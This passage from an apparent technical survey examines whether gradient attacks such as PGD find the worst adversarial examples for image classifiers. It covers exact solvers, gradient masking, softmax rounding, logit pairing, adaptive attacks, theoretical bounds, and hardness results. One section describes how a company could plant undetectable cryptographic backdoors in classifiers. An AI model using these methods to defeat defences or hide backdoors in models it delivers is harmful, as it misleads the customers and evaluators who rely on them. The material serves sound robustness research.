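| Network | Training | ε | Hidden units | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | adversarial | 0.3 | 4,804 | 616 of 9,633 (6.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, three networks | adversarial, one of them mixed | 2/255 | 6,244 each | 151 to 914 (2.3% to 12.3%) |
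| CIFAR-10 | certifiable | 2/255 | 6,244 | 0 of 6,086 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | certifiable | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1 of 2,707 |

The first CIFAR-10 row and the certifiably trained network below it have the same layout and the same ε, so the difference comes mainly from training. Tjeng and colleagues attributed it to the number of undecided units. Two of their MNIST networks shared a layout with 4,804 units. The certifiably trained one had 121 undecided units per image and took 3.5 seconds to check. The adversarially trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds, and about 3% of its digits remained unresolved.

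Later solvers are faster and more general. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems, including image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and a 16-layer VGG network. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through the network on a GPU and combines them with branch and bound. On smaller networks it also uses the mixed-integer formulation. In 2025 its developers added a method that discards parts of a case already known to be safe, which cut the total running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

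A solver may be unable to compute a network's robust accuracy even if the network appears in the contest. Each problem covers one input with its own limits, and a whole set of problems gets at most six hours. For a set of 100 images, that is an average of at most 3.6 minutes per image. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". Zhang and colleagues designed BaB-Attack for models whose robustness must be known precisely, and excluded large vision models because verifiers can't handle them.

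### Are the solvable networks representative?

The networks with the most complete answers differ from those people most want to trust. The certifiably trained residual network classified only 27% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 94% for the RobustBench leader. Certifiable training also makes most hidden units stay on or stay off throughout the box, so the network has fewer linear pieces around each image. This helps the solver and probably helps gradient attacks too. The strong attacks' perfect score on the small certifiably trained network may therefore overstate how well they do on other networks.

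Even the adversarially trained networks in these studies are unusual. Tjeng and colleagues penalized the size of the weights when training theirs, and found in a separate test that setting small weights to zero makes a network easier to verify. When Gowal and colleagues used adversarial training without aiming for verifiability, their solver could not establish a useful limit on the error rate in the time allowed.

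Results on small networks could also overstate how far PGD falls short on large ones. Adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training, so a small network may have to place its decision boundary close to many images. Many adversarial examples would then lie just inside the box, where PGD is most likely to miss them. A larger network might keep the boundary further away, but it might also have more undecided units and more false peaks. Exact results on small networks don't show which effect is stronger.

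Selection affects the images as well as the networks. Solvers finish quickly when an image is clearly safe or when a simple attack breaks it. Images stay undecided when attacks fail and the bounds are too loose to prove safety, and any adversarial example that the attacks missed would be for one of these images. Calculating PGD's success rate only from settled images would therefore overstate it. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with the most undecided images, strong attacks had broken 2,069 images and 914 remained undecided, so the attacks may have found as few as 69% of the vulnerable images.

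## When can every attack run agree and still miss adversarial examples?

Exact solvers showed that gradient attacks miss some adversarial examples on adversarially trained networks. On certain other networks, PGD misses nearly all of them, and its runs can still reach nearly the same loss. The usual cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't lead to them. PGD then stalls or wanders wherever it starts, so restarting it rarely helps.

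### Spoiled gradients and how attackers repaired them

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of each defence had reported that it was robust against attackers with full access to the network, but had not proved it. Seven relied on gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues called this obfuscated gradients and distinguished three kinds.

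**Shattered gradients** come from steps in a model's computation with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero, and just above 0.70 the code jumps to 1111111000.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defence. One of the defences randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw gets a perturbation that suits that draw, but the network then classifies the perturbed image using a different draw.

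**Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to make each image more probable before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the stages, and the product can become almost zero or too large to be useful.

Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient in two main ways. When a component had no useful gradient, they ran the real network forwards but replaced the component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In thermometer encoding, they replaced each sudden jump with a ramp. If a component returns nearly the same image it receives, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient computation. Either way, the gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it still leads to adversarial examples. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws.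 Ten draws per step gave useful gradients for a defence that randomly switches off hidden units.

The table gives one example of each kind, all with pixel changes limited to 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Defence | Source of the problem | Accuracy the developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | sudden jumps | 80% | 30% |
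| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | long computation | 46% | 9% |

The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse, since Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy without the encoding.

Athalye and colleagues judged that Mądry and colleagues' defence does not cause obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks had succeeded on some images without contradicting the published accuracy, and Mądry and colleagues had already run all the tests for typical signs of the problem. But when a paper covered both MNIST and a larger dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested only the larger one. Their judgement is therefore based on the CIFAR-10 network and does not cover the MNIST networks, which contain threshold filters.

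Researchers still find new cases of gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes attacks on defences that compress an image to remove adversarial perturbations. Under a 400-step PGD attack with a large ε, only one of the compression models still appeared robust. Replacing that model's gradient with random noise gave comparable results, so the gradient gave the attacker little or no useful information. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), a comparison with a gradient-free attack pointed to masking in one family of models but not in the others tested.

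### When the softmax rounds the gradient to zero

Gradients can also disappear in a network without any unusual components, through the rounding error mentioned earlier. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

```
gradient of loss = −(probability of wrong class) × (gradient of margin)
probability of wrong class = 1 / (1 + e^margin)
```

Croce and Hein show that with more classes, the true class's slope is multiplied by one minus that class's probability, and each wrong class's slope is multiplied by that wrong class's probability. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, all these factors are close to zero.

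PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a factor of 10^-16 can work as well as 0.1. The attack fails when the factor is too small for the computer to store. The common 32-bit format stores numbers down to about 10^-38 at full precision, and smaller numbers lose digits until they become zero.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one mark, a network's two scores were 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of 36.6. The wrong class had a probability of 1.3 × 10^-16, so the gradient was nonzero. For a similar-looking mark, the scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3 × 10^-43, but the software rounded it to zero, which made the gradient zero for every pixel.

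A hypothetical two-class network shows how this affects random restarts. Each of the image's 784 pixels changes by uε, with u between −1 and 1, and the margin is 100 minus 110 times the average of u. At a random start that average is close to zero, so even among 100,000 starts the margin will typically stay between about 90 and 110. The probability of the wrong class is then below 10^-39, which we assume the computer rounds to zero.

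PGD never takes a step, so all 100,000 runs end exactly where they started, with a recorded loss of zero. Their end points are far apart and nearly at right angles, as Mądry and colleagues observed on real networks. The runs agree perfectly, but they all miss the adversarial example where every u is +1, which has a margin of −10 and a loss of 10.

The margin in this example is linear, so the search is easy, and a single FGSM step on the margin instead of the loss reaches the maximum. Dividing both scores by 10 also works, because the margin on the clean image becomes 10 and the factor becomes 0.000045, which the computer can store.

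These remedies also work on real networks. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding can distort gradients even before they reach zero. Its attack rescales the logits according to the gap between the two highest, and it outperformed attacks that use the cross-entropy or DLR loss.

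Mahmood and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and a simple difference between logits. One of their ballot networks kept 100% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value. With the logit difference, its accuracy in the same setting was 0%. On another version of the network, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 17% at ε = 4/255 to 65% at ε = 16/255, even though every perturbation allowed at the smaller ε is also allowed at the larger one. With the logit difference, accuracy was 0% at both sizes.

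### Logit pairing

In the ballot networks, the software computed the gradient incorrectly. PGD can also fail when the loss landscape itself is misleading, as with logit pairing.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to adversarial training for differences between a network's logits on a clean image and on its adversarial version. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence and 3.9% for their own version of ordinary adversarial training. They also proposed clean logit pairing, described earlier, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Neither method needs adversarial examples, so both take less compute.

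Kannan and colleagues built on the first-order claim, but their multi-step attacks on ImageNet used at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 significantly lowered the network's accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the targeted wrong class on 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different, unreleased networks. The attack results therefore apply directly only to the released network.

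Mosbach and colleagues tested more networks and datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They limited perturbations to ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets. They first ran PGD with default settings, then tuned the step size and number of steps, and finally added restarts, with 10,000 starts per image on MNIST and 100 on the others.

| Dataset and training method | Default PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts |
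|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing (released network) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the logit-based method appears more robust than adversarial training under default PGD, but less robust under the strongest attack. Much of the correction came from tuning the steps. On the released Tiny ImageNet network, tuning lowered accuracy by 21.8 points, and restarts lowered it by another 6.4.

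Some versions of adversarial logit pairing did better. An MNIST network that used it without adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, the same method kept 10.7%, four points more than adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the method may add some robustness, though far less than its developers had claimed. They couldn't rule out that the distorted loss surface explained even this improvement.

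Both groups plotted the loss on two-dimensional slices through the space of images. Engstrom and colleagues found that the surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, with a lower loss near the original image. Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima on the network with clean logit pairing. Softmax saturation probably doesn't explain these bumps, because clean logit pairing and logit squeezing discourage the large gaps between logits that cause it.

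A gradient-free attack also had trouble on these surfaces. Mosbach and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the slope from the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. For the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, accuracy was 54.1% under SPSA, compared with 70.6% under default PGD and 5.0% under tuned PGD with restarts.

The plots alone can't show whether a network is robust. On the MNIST network that kept 88.9% accuracy, the clean image was a local maximum of the plotted surface, which would normally suggest masking. Each plot also shows only two directions in a 784-dimensional input space.

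### Would a histogram of final losses have revealed the problem?

For clean logit pairing on MNIST, a histogram with enough restarts does show that some runs miss adversarial examples that others find. The 10,000 starts described earlier lowered accuracy by 25 points compared with a single start, so on at least a quarter of the digits some runs failed and others succeeded. Five randomly chosen digits would have at least a 76% chance of including one of these.

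The number of starts also matters. If one start in 1,000 succeeds on a digit, 20 runs will probably all miss, while about 100 of 100,000 runs will succeed. Even those 100 successes could be hard to see on the long axis of the 2017 MNIST histograms if all the losses were below 10.

The attack on the released ImageNet network used too few steps. A histogram of ten-step runs shows the loss after ten steps, which may be far below the local maxima that the runs would eventually reach. Plotting loss against the number of steps is more useful here. Engstrom and colleagues did this and found that PGD took longer to converge than on an ordinary network, but still succeeded.

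A saturated softmax produces the most misleading histogram, a single bar at zero. The bar's position is a better warning than its width. A loss of zero after an attack is suspicious if the box is large enough for the attacker to turn the image into a clear example of another class. When the box is small, a low loss could also mean the network is robust.

### When a higher loss makes a weaker attack

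Agreement between runs can also mislead when PGD successfully maximises its loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences from leading conferences. Most of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues, who included Mądry, recommended using a consistent loss, in which "higher loss values result in strictly stronger attacks". With an inconsistent loss, even an optimiser that always finds the global maximum may fail to find an adversarial example.

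For example, one of the 13 defences adds random noise to an image and rejects the image as adversarial if the noise changes the gap between its logits too much. PGD on cross-entropy makes the network extremely confident in a wrong class, and noise noticeably lowers that confidence. Raising the loss further can therefore make the image easier to detect. Every run could end at the same very high loss, yet the defence could reject every result.

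Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the image the same logits as an ordinary image from another class. The developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. This attack reduced it to 17% for the version with one source of noise and 10% for the version with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the defence detected none of the adversarial images.

Another of the defences shows that rescaling the logits may not be enough. Its highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, so cross-entropy gradients were practically useless. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The network computes a list of features for each image and picks the class whose centre is closest to them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore minimised the distance to the centre of each wrong class in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

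*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences it examined. This limits what a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack can show about a new kind of defence.

### Attacks that end in flat regions

Even if the loss stops rising and the surface around the end point is flat, PGD may not have found the highest loss. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, followed ten-step PGD attacks on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and measured how sharply the loss curved at each step. The curvature peaked near the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, then fell almost to zero as the loss levelled off in a region where the network was confidently wrong.

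Their measure concerns curvature with respect to the weights of the final layer. For one image, it is the product of three quantities:

```
(size of weights)² × (sum of p(1 − p) over all classes) × (size of features)²
```

Here p is the probability of each class. The middle term is zero when one class has all the probability, whether or not that class is correct. A flat end point therefore indicates that the network is confident there, but a higher loss may still exist elsewhere in the box.

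The cross-entropy loss can have low curvature and still rise steeply. This can happen when a network is confidently wrong, because the factor multiplying the gradient of the true class's logit is then close to one. If the network is confidently right, the slope and curvature are both close to zero, and PGD can stall.

Walter and colleagues produced the second situation by multiplying the final layer's weights by up to 50. This makes the network more confident without changing which class it ranks highest, so its adversarial examples stay the same. They then measured the loss along attack paths computed on the original network. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for most of the path and then rose sharply.

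### Were these networks unusual?

A defender of Mądry and colleagues can reply that their claim does not cover such networks. Thermometer encoding and random resizing change the network's design, and logit pairing changes its training objective. Engstrom and colleagues point out that adversarial logit pairing also departs from the training method of Mądry and colleagues by including clean images and by using attacks that aim for a particular wrong class instead of maximising the loss on the true one. Under the attacks that defeated logit squeezing on MNIST, the adversarially trained network kept most of its accuracy.

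This reply is reasonable, but masking can occur without an unusual design. Mahmood and colleagues found zero gradients in standard image classifiers without any defence. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing also leave the layers unchanged and add only a smooth penalty during training, so an evaluator would see no sign of masking in the finished network's design.

Adding adversarial training to an unusual design doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Besides thermometer encoding, Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its loss stays constant over tiny distances and then jumps, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. The adversarially trained version had a reported accuracy of 50.0%, but an attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points reduced it to 0.16%.

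Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network uses no random transformations or stepwise encoding, and its softmax wasn't saturated at the end of the plotted attacks. The final losses given earlier were mostly between 0.2 and 3, which means the wrong classes together had between about 18% and 95% of the probability. Rounding to zero therefore can't explain why those runs agreed.

Similar losses from PGD can't rule out a misleading landscape like the one that logit pairing produces. The better evidence against it is that the later attacks, which used different losses and search methods, lowered this network's accuracy only slightly.

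## What does theory say about when gradient search succeeds?

Attacks and exact solvers test one network at a time, but theorists have proved more general results. Some give conditions under which gradient search must get close to the true maximum, while others show that no efficient search can do so on every network.

### A bound from curvature

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the perturbation changes. Suppose that, within a Euclidean distance ε of an image, moving a distance t never changes the gradient by more than βt. If we use the clean image's gradient to predict the loss along a straight path from that image, the error in the slope is at most β times the distance moved. Over a path of length t, that error averages at most βt/2, so the predicted loss is off by at most βt²/2.

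Let g be the gradient at the clean image and |g| its length. On the straight slope, the best move is to go the full distance ε along g, which raises the loss by |g|ε. Allowing for the error in both directions gives:

```
true maximum             ≤  L(x) + |g|ε + βε²/2
loss after one full step ≥  L(x) + |g|ε − βε²/2
gap between them         ≤  βε²
```

For example, if the clean loss is 0.2, the gradient has length 1.5, ε = 0.5 and β = 0.4, one step reaches a loss of at least 0.90, and no allowed perturbation can raise the loss above 1.00. The upper bound can also prove robustness. If the gradient had length 0.6 instead, no allowed perturbation could raise the loss above 0.55, and a loss below 0.69 always means a correct classification.

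If the loss is linear, FGSM finds the best point in the box. That point is a corner, which is ε√n away from an image with n pixel values, so the bound on the gap becomes βnε². For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, nε² is about 3, so β must be below 0.033 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, nε² is about 71, so the same guarantee requires β below 0.0014. The larger box may partly explain why PGD needed so many restarts on MNIST, although β also differs between networks.

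The bound also lets us infer a minimum β from the gap between two attacks' losses. If PGD reaches a loss 1 higher than FGSM's on a CIFAR-10 image, β must be at least 0.33 somewhere in the ball that encloses the box. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network withstood FGSM but not PGD, so its loss was probably strongly curved.

ReLU networks need a different version of this bound, because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite β applies. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) instead use G, the largest change in the gradient anywhere in the ball. The straight-slope prediction is then wrong by at most Gε, and the gap is at most 2Gε. In the first two-pixel network, the gradient of the margin reverses direction within the ball and G is 49.5. The bound therefore allows a gap of 14 in the margin,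 which is too loose to be useful because the true gap is 1.5.

### Penalising distance

Small curvature is sufficient but not necessary, since a sharply curved landscape with a single peak is also easy to climb. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, create such a landscape by replacing the limit on distance with a penalty. In its simplest form, the attacker maximises:

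```
L(x + δ) − (γ/2)·|δ|²
```

The penalty curves the landscape downwards by γ in every direction, and the loss can curve it upwards by at most β. When γ is larger than β, the penalised loss is strongly concave, so gradient ascent can find its global maximum. That maximum also bounds the original problem, where no perturbation of length ε or less can have a loss more than γε²/2 above it.

The drawback is that the developer no longer sets the perturbation's length. At the penalised maximum, the slope of the loss balances the slope of the penalty, so the perturbation's length equals the length of the loss gradient at that point divided by γ. Larger perturbations generally need a smaller γ, and once γ falls below β, the landscape may have several peaks again.

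Sinha and colleagues encountered this limit on MNIST, using a network with smooth activations. At their main setting, the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, but halving the penalty removed this property for more than 10% of them. They acknowledge that their method becomes another heuristic when the attacker can make large perturbations. Networks trained on ordinary gradient attacks were more robust to these perturbations, especially when the attack limited the change to each pixel. Penalising the largest pixel change would not solve the problem, because that penalty doesn't curve the landscape downwards in every direction. The guarantee also excludes ReLU networks.

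We can still use the penalty argument to determine when ordinary PGD succeeds under a hard distance limit. Suppose the clean gradient is longer than 2βε, and PGD takes small steps along the gradient rather than its sign.

1. Within the ball, the gradient changes by at most βε, so its length stays above βε. PGD can't stop in the interior.
2. On the boundary, PGD stops only where the gradient points straight outwards, so the gradient equals γδ for some γ. Since δ has length ε, γ is larger than β.
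3. With this γ as the penalty, the penalised loss is concave and has zero slope at δ. Therefore δ is its global maximum.
4. Every other perturbation in the ball has the same penalty or a smaller one, so none can have a higher loss than δ.

In the numerical example, this condition holds for any ε below 1.875, provided β stays at 0.4 throughout the larger ball. Near that limit, the one-step bound allows a gap of 1.4, but PGD with many steps can stop only at the true maximum.

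The condition is harder to meet when the clean gradient is short, which happens when a network is confident and correct. Sinha and colleagues found that their training made the loss more stable by shortening the gradients near each image. A robust network can therefore fail to meet the condition unless its curvature has also fallen.

### Wide networks with random weights

These arguments assume a value of β. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) instead derive the shape of the landscape from how a network is initialised. Their network has one hidden layer of softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, and all its weights are random, as they are before training. They use a squared loss and a limit on Euclidean distance.

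The main theorem applies when the hidden layer is very wide and ε is small. With high probability, PGD then gets close to a local maximum on the boundary in on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the step size. The proof first shows that the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so every step there makes progress. It then rules out saddle points on the boundary, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. Finally, it shows that a run from a random start won't get stuck near a point of lowest loss.

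The conditions require the network's width to grow at least as fast as the number of inputs to the power 2.5. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 17 million hidden units for an MNIST digit, compared with 1,024 in the fully connected layer of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The limit on ε also shrinks slowly as the network gets wider.

A local maximum need not be global, but Deng and colleagues show that it is for even smaller ε. As the ball shrinks, the gradients at different points in it become nearly parallel. At a local maximum on the boundary, the perturbation must point in the same direction as the gradient, so the local maxima move closer together. Below some threshold, only one remains.

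If ε is a fixed fraction of the input's size, shrinking the input also shrinks ε. Deng and colleagues therefore suggest that small inputs make training easier and may partly explain why Mądry and colleagues found maxima with similar losses. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, PGD escaped points of low loss quickly when the inputs were small and slowly when they were large.

This explanation fits the 2017 results poorly. In the theory, the maxima have similar losses because they lie close together, whereas Mądry and colleagues found end points about as far apart as random points in the box. Both could be true if the end points matched on the few pixels that matter most and differed on the rest, but nobody has shown this for their networks.

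The benefit of small inputs may also disappear during training. Small inputs keep the softplus units near zero, where they are almost linear. But halving every input has the same effect on this network's output as halving every weight in the first layer, so training can move the units out of that range by increasing the weights. Deng and colleagues adversarially trained a network to separate odd from even digits. PGD still escaped easily from low-loss points after a few epochs (passes through the training data), but much less easily after many. They also expect the search to slow down as training lowers the loss, because the gradient shrinks with it.

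### One step on a random network

A single gradient step is often enough to change a random network's classification. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) study a network whose output's sign gives the class. They scale inputs with d values to length √d. With random weights, the output is typically about 1 in size, the gradient's length is about 1, and the curvature is about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. A step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to change the sign.

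For an input the size of an MNIST digit, √d is 28, so the step is about 1/28 (3.6%) of the input's length, ignoring constants. Putting these sizes into the curvature bound with ε = 1 gives a gap of about 0.04 in the output. One step therefore comes close to the best possible perturbation, although the theorem guarantees only a change of sign.

Later results extended this to other random networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width.

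| Result | Hidden layers | Activation | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | one | smooth | less than exponential in d |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one | ReLU | somewhat above d, but far less than exponential |
| Bartlett and colleagues | any fixed number | ReLU | layer widths that don't differ too extremely |
| Montanari and Wu | one or more | almost any | no upper limit |

Montanari and Wu's result is the most general but gives the least information about global optimality, because it establishes near-linearity only along the gradient direction. That is enough to find an adversarial example, but another direction could still change the output much more. Depth also matters, because Bartlett and colleagues show that very deep random networks compute an almost constant function and have no adversarial examples.

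None of these theorems covers a trained image classifier, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. Montanari and Wu cite a result for trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it holds only for at most about √d training examples. For MNIST that is about 28 images, while the standard training set has 60,000. Bubeck and colleagues add that theory does not yet explain why networks trained on one-step attacks remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

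### Networks on which search is hard

The negative results concern worst-case networks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed adversarial example is quick, but an algorithm that could always decide in polynomial time whether one exists would also give a polynomial-time solution to every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

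A small construction shows how a network can encode a hard problem. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause might be "a or not b or c". Let each pixel range from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and build a score from ReLU units:

```
clause "a or not b or c"  =  1 − ReLU(b − a − c)
penalty for variable a    =  M · (a − ReLU(2a − 1))
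score                     =  sum of clauses − sum of penalties
```

The clause term is 0 if a and c are false and b is true, and 1 for every other combination of true and false. The penalty is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The score can therefore equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so finding the maximum solves the puzzle.

If M is large, every corner of this box is a local maximum, and PGD with small steps moves each variable to whichever of 0 and 1 is closer. Starting from a random point therefore amounts to guessing each variable at random. Each clause fails for only one of the eight combinations of values its three variables can take, so a run satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. When a puzzle has thousands of clauses spread over many variables, nearly all runs end close to that share, even if the true maximum satisfies every clause. In *Some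 Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001), Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee satisfying noticeably more than seven eighths of the clauses, even on puzzles that have a solution.

Approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for distance measured as the total change across all pixels. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this distance to within a factor of about ln n for every network, where n is the number of neurons. The proof encodes the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list.

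Their theorem concerns safe distances, within which an algorithm guarantees that no adversarial example exists. It also limits how close an attack can be guaranteed to come to the minimum adversarial distance. If an attack always came within a factor of 3 of that minimum, dividing its distance by 3 would give a safe distance that is also within a factor of 3. The theorem rules out such a safe distance for large n, so it rules out such an attack too.

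Neither proof rules out that search can succeed on the networks people train. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLU units in aircraft collision-avoidance networks. On small trained networks, Weng and colleagues computed safe distances within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact minimum, and did so more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver.

### Adversarial examples planted with a secret key

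Someone can use cryptography to build hard networks deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and adds a backdoor. The backdoor lets the company change the classification of any input by perturbing it slightly.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a secret key is used to sign messages and a public key to check signatures, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The company adds a signature checker to an ordinary network. If small changes to an input encode a valid signature, the network gives the company's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves as before.

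Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who can only query the original and altered networks cannot efficiently find even one input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which is true if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

A customer who reads the weights could notice the checker. But they still couldn't produce a valid signature, provided the network carries out the check exactly, because signature schemes are designed to stay secure when everyone knows the public key. Gradients don't help either, because an efficient gradient attack that found a valid signature would be a way to forge signatures.

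Another construction hides the backdoor from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws random cosine functions of the input and trains only the layer on top. The company draws these functions from a secretly altered distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That assumption rests on the hardness of lattice problems, which cryptographers also use in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple kind of random ReLU network, under the different assumption that a sparse pattern is hard to find in noisy data.

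The altered model can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example. If an efficient attack regularly found these examples, it would reveal the backdoor, so every efficient attack must fail on nearly all of them. The distribution of final losses across PGD restarts must also look the same as on the honest model. The concentration and first-order claims could therefore be true of such a model while the near-optimality claim is false. Planted examples are a demanding test for attacks, but they don't show that honest training creates anything similar by accident.

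### The comparison with training

Mądry and colleagues compared their finding to the belief that training works because a network's loss has many minima of similar value in weight space. The comparison has some mathematical support. Bubeck and colleagues note that a random network of infinite width with certain polynomial activations is a spin glass, a model from physics with a well-understood landscape of peaks and valleys. This landscape is a function of the input, but researchers have also used spin glasses to model the loss as a function of the weights.

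However, a developer can often check how good a minimum is. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so a training loss of 0.01 is within 0.01 of the lowest possible value. An attacker who reaches a loss of 0.8 can't make the same check, because the highest loss in the box is unknown.

The two searches also have different purposes. A developer needs only one good set of weights, and it matters little if a slightly better set exists. An evaluator must know that no allowed perturbation fools the network before calling an image robust, so missing a single peak in the loss can make the conclusion wrong.

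Some of the similarity between minima in weight space comes from symmetry. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 1,024 units can be arranged in 1,024! (1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1) orders with the same loss. Swapping two pixels of an image generally changes the output, so similar losses in the box need another explanation. Widening a network also gives the developer more weights to adjust but doesn't give the attacker more pixels.

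Adversarial training weakens the comparison further because it changes the landscape that the attacker searches. Each update lowers the loss at perturbations that PGD has found. It does not directly lower peaks that PGD never reaches, so these can remain high while the peaks PGD does reach become lower and more similar.

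## Does adversarial training need the inner maximisation to be solved?

The claim is that training on PGD examples lowers the true worst-case loss. Each training step lowers the loss at one perturbation per image but also changes the loss at every other perturbation in the box. The worst-case loss falls only if the loss at every perturbation ends up below the old maximum.

### Danskin's theorem and a faulty corollary

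Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, describes how a maximum changes when the function underneath it changes. For one image, let g(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest loss over all allowed perturbations. The theorem assumes that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, that g has a gradient with respect to the weights for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. If the weights start to move in a direction d, the worst-case loss then changes at this rate:

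```
slope of φ in direction d  =  max over all maximisers δ*  of  d · (gradient of g(θ, δ*) in the weights)
```

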